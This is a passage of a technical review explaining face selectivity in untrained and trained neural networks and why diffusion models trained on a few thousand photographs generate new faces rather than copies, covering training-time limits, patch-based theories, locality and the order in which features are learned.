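Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, filled AlexNet's filters with random numbers and, without any training, recorded the outputs of its last convolutional layer. The test images were greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the layer's 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces than to the other images.

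A few dozen units would pass this test by chance, since the researchers did not correct for testing so many. But the selected units also responded more to faces in four new sets of images, which units selected by chance would not do. Scrambling the faces reduced the responses to the level for other objects, so the units were not just reacting to skin texture or isolated eyes. A simple classifier could tell faces from other pictures using the outputs of 465 face-selective units, almost as well as it could using the whole layer.

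To find out what the units responded to, Baek and colleagues fed in thousands of images made of light and dark blobs and averaged them, giving more weight to those that produced stronger responses. The averages had a face-like arrangement. A random network can produce such units because it contains so many random combinations of local patterns that some will happen to fit any arrangement that is simple and consistent enough.

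Baek and colleagues repeated the search with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found units selective for 39 of them, including gazanias, a daisy-like flower. Classes whose pictures produced similar responses throughout the layer tended to have more selective units. The researchers think faces stand out because their layout is simple. On this account, most everyday categories lack a layout that a random network can pick out, which would explain why the other 961 classes had no selective units.

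When Baek and colleagues trained the network on pictures with few faces, its units became less selective for faces and it got worse at detecting them. Even training on the ordinary ImageNet collection, which includes faces but has no category for them, made the units less selective. Selectivity rose above its untrained level only when they added a set of face images to the training data.

Le and colleagues had found almost nothing in their own untrained network. The difference in results is probably mostly due to the tests. Le and colleagues used unaligned faces and thousands of different objects, while Baek and colleagues used centred, matched faces and only four kinds of object. A unit that responds to two dark patches above a third could do well at telling faces from hands, horns, flowers and chairs, but badly when the test includes every kind of object with dark patches.

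### What face selectivity shows

These experiments may mean that faces need little or no special learning, because the features a network learns from other objects, or even has at random, are already nearly enough. They may instead mean that the test for "face-selective" is too weak and picks up simple cues of shape or contrast that faces share with other things. A reviewer of an early version of *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* argued for the second explanation, noting that the face and object pictures came from different collections and could differ in resolution, background, contrast and brightness. The reviewer also objected to sorting channels into "selective" and "not selective" instead of measuring how selective they were. The published paper includes a further test with images that neuroscientists use to locate face regions in the brain, and the channels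 still responded more strongly to faces than to tools. *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks* (2025) raises the same concern about edges, textures and spatial frequency, and adds control images to address it.

Whether a unit counts as face-selective also depends on the measure. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, applied four common measures of face selectivity to one trained network. Up to 20 percent of the units in a layer were face-selective by one measure, but at most 3 percent were by the others. Lado and Dobs also compared the measures with lesioning, which means disabling a filter and measuring how much the network's performance on faces drops. Even the measure that best matched lesioning correlated only weakly with it, with a magnitude of 0.29. From the middle layers onward, the measures agreed with one another less in an untrained network than in a trained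 one. A face-selective unit in an untrained network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that unit to process faces.

Biological face cells have a similar problem. In 2022, Ponce, Livingstone, Kreiman and colleagues noted that monkey neurons known for responding to faces also respond to clocks, fruits and single eyes. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports that these cells' responses to face-like objects are driven mostly by the parts that stand in for the eyes. The cells respond to these parts, such as an egg yolk, even when the parts are shown alone and no longer resemble eyes.

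Khosla and Wehbe (2026) make the most direct attempt to separate the two readings in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*. They trained networks from scratch, without labels, to predict activity in the human brain's face area, using scans of people looking at thousands of everyday scenes. They trained another version without any scene that contained a person, and tested both on a separate collection of photographs in which every pixel was labelled. For each simulated point in the face area, they measured how well the parts of a picture that activated it overlapped with the parts labelled "head", with 1 being a perfect match. Removing people from training reduced the typical overlap from about 0.13 to about 0.08, but 1,935 points still matched heads best, compared with 2,192 before. The pattern held when they removed animals as well.

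The optimal stimuli for the networks trained on all the scenes were face-like images with large and small overlapping circles, while those for the networks trained without people were concentric circles. Earlier studies had found that concentric rings strongly activate the brain's face area, so this response is probably a real property of the area and not an accident of the model. Khosla and Wehbe conclude that the face area responds to general visual patterns that are typical of faces. Their result is weaker evidence about whether faces are needed for learning, because the training signal came from people who had seen faces all their lives. Networks of the same design with random weights matched sky, grass and road, which suggests that untrained face detectors do not work well in ordinary scenes.

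These findings make the two readings compatible, at least for detection. Features learned from other objects can detect faces fairly well because a few simple cues are enough to separate a face from most other things. But the second reading does undermine the inference from "this unit responds to faces" to "this network has the concept of a face". Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, trained copies of one network on five combinations of tasks and checked which parts of a face-like object led each copy to classify it as a face. Only the copy trained both to identify people and to categorise objects relied on eye-like features, as humans do.

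Monkey recordings also suggest that telling faces apart takes more than general features. If a face cell used only those features, its axis would be the same for faces as for objects. In Shi and colleagues' recordings, the two axes matched only until the cells switched to telling one face from another. Networks may not need the same switch, since Xu and colleagues' face-deprived network separated 133 people slightly better than the ordinary one did. However, it had tens of thousands of labelled photographs to learn from.

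Concentric circles are enough to pick out many of the heads in a photograph, but they contain almost none of the information a generative model needs to draw a face.

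## How many photographs does a model need before it invents new faces, and why so few?

A diffusion model has to generate every pixel of a face, yet it can learn to produce new faces from somewhere between a thousand and a hundred thousand small photographs. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found this range by training pairs of models on separate sets of photographs and comparing the results. The exact number depends partly on how long training lasts, because a model that produces new faces early in training may later start copying its training photographs.

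### Two models with no photographs in common

Kadkhodaie and colleagues shrank the CelebA photographs to 80 by 80 pixels, removed near-duplicates, and drew two sets with no picture in common. They trained one denoiser on each set, and repeated this with sets of one to 100,000 photographs. The two largest sets together used almost the whole collection. Every denoiser was a U-Net with 7.6 million weights.

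The team compared two denoisers by generating a picture with each from the same starting noise. Generation follows the score step by step, so two models with the same score should produce the same face. If the faces differ, the models learned different distributions.

With 1 to 100 photographs per set, each model reproduced pictures from its own training set almost exactly. With 1,000, each produced a close but partly distorted copy of a training photograph. With 100,000, the two models produced nearly identical faces that didn't resemble any photograph in either training set.

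The team also measured how well each denoiser cleaned up training photographs and unseen ones. As the training sets grew, the denoisers did better on unseen photographs and worse on training photographs. With 100,000 training photographs, performance on the two matched at every noise level. This is the usual check for overfitting, but it is weaker than comparing generated faces, because two models can have the same average error and still denoise individual pictures differently.

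The agreement was not perfect even with 100,000 photographs. In one published example, two models started from the same noise and followed similar paths for about half of the generation process, but then produced different faces.

Later experiments showed that a network with plenty of room to store its training pictures can still produce new faces, so the change need not mean that this network ran out of room. A rough count is consistent with that explanation, since a thousand pictures of this size contain 6.4 million pixel values, slightly fewer than the network's 7.6 million weights, while 100,000 contain 640 million. But neighbouring pixels are so alike that a photograph takes much less space to store than its pixel count suggests.

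### Bedrooms and larger pictures

This behavior does not seem to be specific to faces. Kadkhodaie and colleagues repeated the experiment with bedroom photographs from the LSUN collection, which had not been aligned the way software aligned the eyes in CelebA. As the training sets grew, the models again went from copying their training images to generating nearly the same images as each other. With 100,000 photographs, they performed almost equally well on training and unseen images. For bedrooms shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, 20,000 photographs per set were enough for two smaller networks to generate nearly identical rooms.

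The experiment could easily have missed a smaller advantage for faces, such as needing half as many pictures as bedrooms, because each training set was ten times the size of the one before. The results did differ visibly at 100 pictures, where the bedroom models combined patches from several training images instead of reproducing one.

The number of photographs needed also grew much more slowly with picture size than the curse of dimensionality would suggest. The team trained denoisers on pictures from 20 to 160 pixels on a side, enlarging the network to match, and looked for how many photographs it took for the gap between training and test performance to become small. Larger pictures needed more photographs, but going from 80 to 160 pixels, which adds 19,200 dimensions, required a much smaller increase than going from 40 to 80. This is probably because, once the coarse content of a picture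 is fixed, its fine detail depends mostly on the nearby parts of the picture.

### Why perfect training would produce only copies

The training objective itself favours copying. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, set out the reason. For a finite set of training photographs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, one can write down the denoiser with the lowest possible training error without training any network:

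$$f^*(y) = \sum_i w_i(y)\,x_i, \qquad w_i(y) = \frac{e^{-\lVert y-x_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert y-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

Here $y$ is the noisy picture and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The weight $w_i$ is the probability that $y$ started out as photograph $i$, so the output is a weighted average of the training photographs alone.

Suppose there are only two photographs, at squared distances of 100 and 104 from the noisy picture. When the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 10, the nearer photograph gets 55 percent of the weight. At a variance of 1 it gets 88 percent, and at 0.25 it gets 99.97 percent. In practice the weight shifts even faster, because each step moves the picture toward the nearer photograph, which raises that photograph's weight at the next step, until the picture is an exact copy of it.

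A model that invents faces has therefore not reached the optimum of its training objective. We have to explain both why training stops short of that optimum and why the result still looks like a face.

### Stopping before the copying starts

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that limiting training time does much to keep a model from copying its training photographs. They trained U-Nets with about 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale CelebA photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 pictures and checked how many were copies. They classed a picture as a copy if its nearest training photograph was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

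Picture quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, where a step is one adjustment of the network's weights. This figure did not depend on $n$, the number of photographs. Copying began later, at around $300n$ steps. The gap between these two points is the period in which the model produces good faces that are not copies:

| | 1,024 photographs | 32,768 photographs |
|---|---|---|
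| Good faces appear | about 100,000 steps | about 100,000 steps |
| Copying begins ($300n$) | about 307,000 steps | about 9.8 million steps |
| Length of the gap | about 207,000 steps | about 9.7 million steps |

By the same arithmetic, the gap closes at about 333 photographs, since $300 \times 333$ is roughly 100,000. With fewer, the model starts copying before its faces are good.

The measurements for 1,024 photographs fit this pattern. None of the generated pictures counted as copies after 190,000 steps, but 47.2 percent did after 1.62 million. The 9.8 million figure for the larger set is an extrapolation, because the runs that located the onset of copying lasted only one to four million steps. Bonnaire and colleagues also trained on 32,768 photographs for 11 million steps, and the error on unseen pictures was still close to the error on training pictures. However, that run went only slightly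 past the predicted onset, and a network of this size may be unable to store so many faces however long it trains.

The number of times a network sees each photograph cannot alone explain when it starts copying. Each step used 512 photographs, so at $300n$ steps the network had seen every photograph about 153,600 times, whatever the size of the set, and repetition could have explained the timing. To test this, the team trained on sets of 128 to 512 photographs and used the whole set at every step. All the networks then saw each photograph equally often at any given step, but those with more photographs still started copying later, in proportion to $n$.

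The team's explanation is that the copying solution is hard to fit. At low noise, the ideal denoiser $f^*$ changes abruptly as $y$ moves from near one training photograph to near another. Networks tend to fit smooth functions first and abrupt changes much later. The smooth part of the solution is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, while the abrupt part depends on the particular photographs.

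They worked this out exactly for a simplified network that trains only its last layer, on data drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The error splits into independent components, each of which shrinks during training as $e^{-c\lambda\tau}$, where $\tau$ is training time, $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ measures how easily the network learns that component. The components shared by the whole population have large values of $\lambda$ that do not depend on the number of photographs, $n$. For the components that lead to memorization, $\lambda$ falls roughly as $1/n$, so doubling the number of photographs roughly doubles the time the network takes to learn them.

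Doubling the network's width roughly halved both the time to good faces and the time to copying, so the number of photographs at which the gap between them closes hardly changed. But the networks had only 1 to 16 million weights, and the team trained them using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Most diffusion models use Adam, which produced the same two stages in far fewer steps in the team's tests on synthetic data. The 100,000 and $300n$ figures therefore apply to this setup, and the proportionality to $n$ is the more general finding.

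### How closely do the two models agree?

A model can generate pictures biased toward its training photographs without copying any of them. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) reused the 32-by-32 setup with sets of 1,024 faces. They trained 15 models and, at each stage of training, compared the pictures that different models generated from the same noise.

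At first the models grew more alike, until models trained on different faces generated nearly identical pictures, even with only 1,024 photographs each. As training continued, their pictures began to differ more. The error on unseen photographs was still falling when this began and reached its minimum considerably later. By then, some generated faces had features that closely resembled those of the nearest training photograph, although fewer than one in a thousand met the usual definition of a copy.

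The denoisers' outputs on noisy photographs showed the same change. Early in training, how much two models disagreed about a photograph didn't depend on whether one of them had trained on it, but later it did. Engineers often stop training when the error on unseen data is lowest, but by then these models' outputs were already being pulled toward photographs of particular people.

To find the cause, the team trained networks on artificial sequences of 16 symbols generated by a hierarchy of rules, for which they could compute the exact best denoiser. The networks learned short-range rules before long-range ones. Training on 12,000 sequences was enough for them to learn every level of the hierarchy except the top one. After that, each network kept getting closer to the exact answer, but by relying on accidents of its own training set. With 70,000 sequences, this bias was negligible. The effect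 is not peculiar to neural networks, since it also appeared in a simple formula.

Applied to faces, this suggests that 1,024 photographs are enough to learn the coarse structure, while the finer features come partly from individual faces in the training set. The step from sequences to faces is indirect, because nobody knows the exact best denoiser for faces. The measurements also compare images by pixel distance, which can miss a resemblance that a person would notice.

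Models trained on 100,000 photographs also differ, but in much finer detail. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, replicated the split-data result at 80 by 80 pixels, including with two other training objectives. They then added noise to existing photographs and compared the directions in which two U-Net denoisers would change them. A cosine similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The similarity was close to 1 at high noise but only 0.55 at the lowest noise level, $\sigma = 0.001$.

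The pictures still looked alike. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in the original experiment, noise of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level in an ordinary digital photograph. The original experiment could not have detected this disagreement, because Kadkhodaie and colleagues stopped generating when the remaining noise reached 0.05. Pavlova and Wei found that the denoiser barely improved a photograph at that noise level and made it worse at lower levels.

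This makes little difference to whether the models can produce convincing faces. It matters more for the claim that they learned the same distribution. The upper bound that Kadkhodaie and colleagues place on the gap between the learned distribution $p_\theta$ and the true distribution $p$ adds up the excess denoising error over all noise levels:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,p_\theta) \le \int_0^\infty \left[\mathrm{MSE}(f_\theta,\sigma^2) - \mathrm{MSE}(f_{\text{best}},\sigma^2)\right]\sigma^{-3}\,d\sigma$$

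The left side measures how far apart the two distributions are. MSE is the average squared denoising error, and $f_{\text{best}}$ is the ideal denoiser for all faces, including those outside the training set. Because of the factor $\sigma^{-3}$, the same excess error counts a thousand times as much at a noise level of 0.005 as at 0.05. The evidence for a shared distribution is therefore good for a face's visible structure but weak for its finest detail. Disagreement at low noise may also help explain why estimates of intrinsic dimension that rely on low-noise scores vary so much between networks.

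### Patterns that follow the contours

Limited training time explains why a model does not copy, but a model could avoid copying and still produce nonsense. To see what makes the results look like faces, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined how a trained denoiser responds to small changes in a noisy picture $y$. From these responses they computed a set of patterns $e_1, e_2, \dots$, at right angles to one another. Because they had removed all additive constants from the network, its output was a weighted sum of the patterns:

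$$f(y) = \lambda_1 a_1 e_1 + \lambda_2 a_2 e_2 + \dots, \qquad a_k = e_k\cdot y$$

Here $a_k$ is the amount of pattern $k$ in the noisy picture, and $\lambda_k$, usually between 0 and 1, is the fraction of it that the denoiser keeps. Both the patterns and the fractions change with the picture, whereas eigenfaces are the same for every face.

If one knew the clean picture $x$, and pattern $k$ had strength $b_k$ in it, the best fraction to keep would be

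$$\lambda_k = \frac{b_k^2}{b_k^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, a pattern of strength 3 in the clean picture keeps 90 percent of its weight, and one of strength 0.5 keeps 20 percent. This method, called shrinkage, preserves patterns that stand out from the noise and suppresses the rest.

Shrinkage works well only if a few patterns account for most of the picture. Up to a factor of two, the remaining squared error is $M\sigma^2 + \lVert x-x_M\rVert^2$, where $M$ is the number of patterns stronger than the noise and $x_M$ is the picture rebuilt from those patterns. Before shrinkage, a noisy picture of 6,400 pixels has a squared error of $6{,}400\sigma^2$. If 100 patterns capture nearly all of the clean picture, the error drops to about $100\sigma^2$.

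For a denoiser trained on 100,000 faces, the patterns were ripples that ran along the contours of the particular face and filled the smooth areas between them. The denoiser kept most of the broad ripples and less of the fine ones. The researchers called such a set of patterns a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis and argued that networks have a built-in preference for it. Photographs of faces alone cannot establish this, because the network might have learned that these patterns suit faces. They therefore trained denoisers on artificial pictures for which they knew the best patterns.

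One set of pictures consisted of smooth regions separated by smooth curves. Mathematicians had already shown that patterns of this kind are close to the best possible for such pictures, and had worked out how fast the error can fall as the noise falls. The best squared error is proportional to $\sigma^{2\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ measures how smooth the regions and curves are. With $\alpha = 4$, halving $\sigma$ cuts the error to about a third. Networks trained on 100,000 such pictures closely matched the predicted rates for several values of $\alpha$. The test covers only the rate, so the networks' errors could still have been larger than necessary by a constant factor.

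The same preference made the networks worse at other pictures that are simple to describe. Five numbers specify a picture of a plain disk: two for its position, one for its size, and two for the brightness of the disk and the background. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps five patterns and removes everything else. The trained network kept those five patterns, but it also kept ripples along the edge and in the background, which let extra noise through. The number of unnecessary patterns grew as the noise fell. When the training set was a single face at different brightnesses, the best denoiser needed one pattern, but the network kept several.

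In the most informative test, the team applied the same random rearrangement of pixels to all 100,000 training photographs. The shuffled pictures contain the same information as the originals, and a denoiser that undid the shuffle would perform just as well on them. Shuffling also preserves the distances between pictures, so their intrinsic dimension is the same. But the network did much worse on them. A low intrinsic dimension therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will learn easily. Networks learn faces easily partly because nearby pixels in a photograph are related.

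Kadkhodaie and colleagues do not define this family of patterns precisely. They suspect that convolution produces the ripples, and that the ripples follow contours because of how convolution interacts with the network's rectifiers, which set negative values to zero.

### Faces as mosaics of patches

Kamb and Ganguli offer an account that can predict individual pictures. They derive the denoiser with the lowest training error possible under two constraints on a convolutional network. The first is locality, meaning each output pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. The second is translation symmetry, or equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

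The result is the copying formula applied to patches instead of whole photographs. At pixel $p$, in the notation used above, the output is

$$f(y)_p = \sum_q w_q\,c_q, \qquad w_q \propto e^{-\lVert y_{\Omega_p}-q\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $y_{\Omega_p}$ is the patch of the noisy picture around $p$, the sum runs over every patch $q$ in every training photograph, and $c_q$ is the central pixel of that patch. Each small area moves toward a patch from the training set, but areas far apart can move toward patches from different photographs. The finished picture is a mosaic in which overlapping patches roughly fit together.

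Both constraints contribute. With translation symmetry alone, a model could generate only shifted copies of its training photographs. With locality alone, it could combine patches from different photographs, but only in their original positions.

In the simplest example, the training set has two images, one all black and one all white. An unconstrained denoiser could generate only those two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the formula generates a huge variety of black-and-white designs in which the centre of every 3-by-3 patch has the patch's majority colour.

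Patches also make the statistical problem smaller. An 80-by-80 photograph contains 5,776 overlapping patches of 5 by 5 pixels, so a thousand photographs supply nearly six million examples. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026), which extends the account to images made of discrete symbols, compares the number of possible images with the number of possible patches. There are about $10^{9864}$ possible 64-by-64 greyscale images, but only about $10^{60}$ possible 5-by-5 patches. That is still far too many to list, but the number of possible patches doesn't grow with the size of the picture. The explanation weakens for small training sets and large patches, and when a patch covers the whole picture, the formula again produces only copies of the training images.

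To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained convolutional networks, measured how large a patch each one used at each noise level, and put those sizes into the formula. The patches were large at the start of generation and less than about five pixels wide near the end. They then ran the network and the formula from the same starting noise and compared the pictures. On 32-by-32-pixel CelebA faces, the formula matched a ResNet with a median $r^2$ of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The formula itself needed no training, although its patch sizes came from the trained networks.

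For a U-Net trained on the same faces, the theory fitted better, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90, when it required each patch to come from the same position in a training photograph. The U-Net's faces were better structured than the ResNet's. At any one step, the ResNet could use a region at most 17 pixels wide from the 32-pixel-wide picture, while the U-Net could use the whole picture and therefore determine each pixel's position. The U-Net did not use position in this way on the other collections of images. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that it did on CelebA because the eyes, nose and mouth appear in similar places in every photograph. This alignment probably helped the U-Net assemble patches into a coherent face.

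The theory also explains why networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves. Late in generation, each area of the image develops without information about how many legs or sleeves are forming elsewhere. The formula produced the same errors when it started from the same noise.

Many current image generators include attention layers, which let distant parts of a picture influence one another directly. For one such network trained on CIFAR-10, the patch formula's median $r^2$ fell to 0.77, still above the copying formula's 0.48. The network often seemed to produce a more coherent object where the formula produced a mosaic. Bonnaire and colleagues' U-Nets also used attention and still produced new faces, so a network can avoid copying without computing each pixel only from nearby ones.

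### Does locality come from the network or the photographs?

Any explanation that starts from convolution has difficulty accounting for attention-based networks. In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) compared trained diffusion models with the ideal copying denoiser and found a similar bias toward local operations across a variety of architectures. The cause may therefore be something the models share, such as their training data.

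Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue for this directly. They point out that the best possible linear denoiser, known as the Wiener filter, shows similar locality although it has no convolutional layers. Using the formula given in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), and leaving out a scaling factor, one can write its output as

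$$\hat x = \mu + \sum_k \frac{v_k}{v_k+\sigma^2}\,\big[u_k\cdot(y-\mu)\big]\,u_k$$

For face photographs, $\mu$ is the average face, the $u_k$ are the eigenfaces, and $v_k$ is the variance of the training photographs along eigenface $k$. The filter is another form of shrinkage, with eigenfaces as its fixed patterns. It removes most of the weight from eigenfaces along which real faces vary less than the noise. When pixels are correlated mainly with their neighbours, the filter also estimates each pixel mainly from its neighbours.

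Faces are a good test because some of their correlations span long distances. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 relied on a local area around each pixel. For aligned faces from CelebA-HQ, *Locality in Image Diffusion Models* reports that this area was no longer local, and the output at one pixel could depend on correlated pixels across the eyes. The researchers could also make a trained network depend on almost any arrangement of pixels they chose by altering the correlations between pixels in the training images, using changes too small to see.

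These results are strong evidence that the data determine which pixels a network uses. Lukoianov and colleagues built a denoiser on this principle. It works much like patch matching, but it compares the pixels that the Wiener filter identifies as relevant instead of a square patch. It matched a trained diffusion model's output better than earlier hand-designed formulas did.

The network's design still appears to matter. Shuffling the pixels rearranges the eigenfaces but leaves their variances unchanged, so a Wiener filter would remove noise from shuffled faces exactly as well as from ordinary ones. The network in the shuffling experiment, however, did much worse. This suggests that correlations in the photographs determine which pixels are useful, while the network's design determines how easily it can learn to use them. If so, Kamb and Ganguli's formula can predict a convolutional network's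 output well even if convolution is not the only source of locality.

The linear filter also helps explain why two models trained on different people can produce similar outputs. *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that a linear denoiser's training error depends only on the photographs' average and the covariances between their pixels. Two random sets of 100,000 faces have almost the same average and covariances, so linear denoisers trained on them would be nearly identical. But a linear denoiser can generate only random mixtures of eigenfaces, which look like blurred faces. To draw a sharp eyelid or a single clean hairline, a model has to learn regularities that averages and covariances do not capture.

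## Which features are learned first?

In experiments on diffusion models, networks learn the statistics of pixel pairs before those of larger groups, and they tend to learn features that change many pixels before features that change few. The convolutional networks in most of these experiments also learn small patches before whole objects. The order in which features appear while a trained model generates a single picture is different, and often the reverse.

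### Pairs of pixels before larger groups

In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) tracked which features denoisers learn first by testing them on fake photographs. They measured the average picture in a collection and the covariance between every two pixels, then drew random pictures from the Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same average and covariances. For faces, these fakes look like the blurred faces that a linear denoiser generates. If a denoiser cleans up the fakes as well as it cleans up real photographs, it is not yet using any feature that only the real ones have.

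The team trained U-Nets on small greyscale pictures from CIFAR-10. For about the first 1,000 training steps, the networks did no better on real pictures than on the Gaussian copies. After that, the error on real pictures kept falling while the error on the copies levelled off. Within the first 1,000 steps, the networks learned the average picture before the covariances. The team found the same sequence with 100,000 CelebA photographs of 80 by 80 pixels, though the measurements were noisier. They call this tendency to learn simpler statistics first a simplicity bias.

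To explain it, they analysed artificial data built from two fixed patterns, $g$ and $h$:

$$x = a\,g + b\,h + z$$

Here $z$ is noise, and $a$ and $b$ are random amounts that vary from picture to picture. The amount $a$ follows a bell curve with a large variance, so $g$ stands out in the covariances. The amount $b$ is either plus or minus a fixed value. The researchers reduced the noise along $h$ so that the total variance along it is no larger than in any ordinary direction. As a result, $h$ does not stand out in the variances and shows up only in fourth-order statistics, which involve products of four pixel values. Bardone and colleagues compare $g$ to a broad variation in brightness and $h$ to a small, edge-like pattern.

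Their denoiser has a single unit with one adjustable pattern $w$, which starts out random. Its initial overlap with $h$ is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixels. Each training step moves $w$ toward $h$ by an amount proportional to the cube of that overlap. For a 32 by 32 picture, the overlap is about 1/32 and its cube about 1/33,000, so progress is extremely slow at first. The team proved that this denoiser can find $g$ from slightly more than $d$ samples, but needs at least about $d^3$ to find $h$. For that picture, $d$ is about a thousand and $d^3$ about a billion.

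The U-Net on CIFAR-10 learned much faster than that. It began to use higher-order statistics after about 1,000 steps of 100 pictures each, or about 100,000 pictures. Bardone and colleagues point out that even a requirement of $d^2$ pictures, which more specialised methods might achieve, would not fully explain this speed.

The proof for $d^3$ assumes that $a$ and $b$ vary independently. If they are positively correlated, and $w$ happens to start with overlaps of the same sign with both patterns, the denoiser finds $h$ from only slightly more than $d$ samples. This is because the correlation affects the covariances, so the pairwise statistics already point partly toward $h$. For example, $g$ could be a difference in brightness between the two sides of a face, and $h$ the edge of the shadow beside the nose. Light from one side produces both, so a network that has learned the difference in brightness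 needs fewer samples to learn the edge.

This could partly explain why natural concepts are easy to learn. The members of a natural concept share many properties that tend to occur together. If the simple and complex statistics of faces have common causes, learning the simple ones would help a network learn the complex ones. This is an inference, since Bardone and colleagues do not discuss natural concepts and their theorem is about two artificial patterns.

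The proofs also rely on keeping the length of $w$ fixed. Without that restriction, training can shrink $w$ to zero before it finds $h$, even when the denoiser has exactly the right formula for the data. In the team's experiments, making the network wider usually solved this problem, so it may not matter much for large networks.

### Outlines or patches?

Pairwise statistics include both the broad outline of a face and the similarity of neighbouring pixels. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, worked out which of these a linear denoiser learns first. At noise level $\sigma$, the error in the network's weights for eigenface $k$ shrinks with training time $\tau$ as

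$$e^{-c(\sigma^2+v_k)\tau}$$

where $v_k$ is the variance of the photographs along that eigenface and $c$ is a constant. With $\sigma = 1$, the network learns an eigenface with a variance of 99 fifty times as fast as one with a variance of 1. The effect on generated pictures is similar. An eigenface with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to reach its proper strength. Since the eigenfaces with the most variance are the coarse ones, a linear denoiser should learn outlines before details. Researchers call this preference spectral bias.

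Wang and Pehlevan tested the prediction on FFHQ faces shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. In a fully connected network, where each unit can use the whole image, rough facial contours appeared early and fine details later. A feature with a tenth of the variance took two to three times as long to learn, compared with ten times as long in the linear theory.

By contrast, early pictures from a convolutional U-Net trained on the same faces contained small, internally consistent patches but no facial contours. The eigenfaces that were too weak at the start all gained strength at about the same time, whatever their variance. The researchers think small filters tie coarse and fine patterns together, so the network learns many of them at once. Networks with four channels (separate filters in each layer) still learned coarse patterns first, while those with 128 learned nearly everything together.

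The common description of learning as "coarse to fine" fits fully connected networks much better than the convolutional ones that usually generate faces. Wang and Pehlevan found that early in training, their U-Net was close to a linear filter acting on small neighbourhoods. Such a filter uses only pairwise statistics, mostly those of nearby pixels, so this finding is compatible with the tests on Gaussian copies.

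### From parts to wholes

A network that starts with patches still has to learn how they fit together. *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) studies this with artificial data that, like a face, consists of parts made of smaller parts. The data come from a simple grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model. A symbol at the top expands into $s$ symbols, each of these expands into $s$ more, and so on for $L$ levels, giving a sequence of $s^L$ visible symbols. Every symbol has $m$ alternative expansions, called synonyms, much as different arrangements of edges can form a nose.

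A learner can discover synonyms from their surroundings, because two expansions of the same symbol occur in the same contexts. Once it treats them as equivalent, it can look for patterns one level higher. But the clues get fainter with each level. If the vocabulary has $V$ symbols, the correlation that reveals the rules at level $\ell$ has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{V^3m^{\ell+2}}$. With $P$ training examples, random variation produces spurious correlations of about $1/\sqrt{V^2mP}$. The real correlation becomes detectable when the two are equal, which gives

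$$P \approx V m^{\ell+1}.$$

Each further level therefore takes about $m$ times as many examples. The team trained U-Nets on sets of different sizes, generated 1,024 sequences from each, and counted how many followed the rules at each level. The networks learned the lowest-level rules from the fewest examples, and the number of examples needed grew with each level about as fast as the formula predicts. With too few examples, a network generated sequences that were correct over short stretches but made no sense as a whole.

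These numbers are small compared with the number of possible sequences. For example, a grammar with 16 symbols, four synonyms for each and ten levels of binary branching produces sequences of 1,024 symbols, and more than $10^{600}$ of them are grammatical. By the formula, a network would need about 67 million examples to learn all the rules. In general, the requirement grows as a power of the sequence length instead of exponentially, so data with this structure avoids the curse of dimensionality. *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero's doctoral thesis (2025), studies locality and hierarchy as two kinds of structure that can make high-dimensional data learnable.

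A diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs went through similar stages, although photographs do not come from such an orderly grammar. It first produced textures, then larger areas of colour and vague shapes. After 10,000 training steps it produced recognisable parts of objects that did not fit together, and whole objects came later. To measure this, Favero and colleagues passed real and generated pictures through an image classifier and compared its responses layer by layer. The classifier's early layers respond to local features and its deeper layers to more abstract properties. The generated pictures came to match the real ones in the early layers first, then in progressively deeper ones. The model saw each photograph at most once in those 10,000 steps, so copying cannot explain the early stages.

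Aligned faces may be easier to learn than this theory suggests. A network that uses position in the image, as Kamb and Ganguli's U-Net did on CelebA, does not have to infer where an eye belongs from the rest of the face.

### Rules that take longer to learn than to copy

Some regularities are so hard to find that a model starts copying its training examples first. Wang, Finn and Liu demonstrated this in *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), using black-and-white pictures of 6 by 6 cells divided into groups of equal size. Every group had to contain an even number of cells of one colour. This parity rule is hard to learn because knowing all but two of the cells in a group gives no clue to the colour of either remaining cell. Pairwise statistics reveal the rule when groups have two cells, but with groups of six it is visible only when all six cells are considered together.

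The researchers trained diffusion models on 4,096 of these pictures and recorded when at least 90 percent of the generated pictures obeyed the rule:

| Cells per group | Training steps to learn the rule |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1,000 |
| 3 | about 10,000 |
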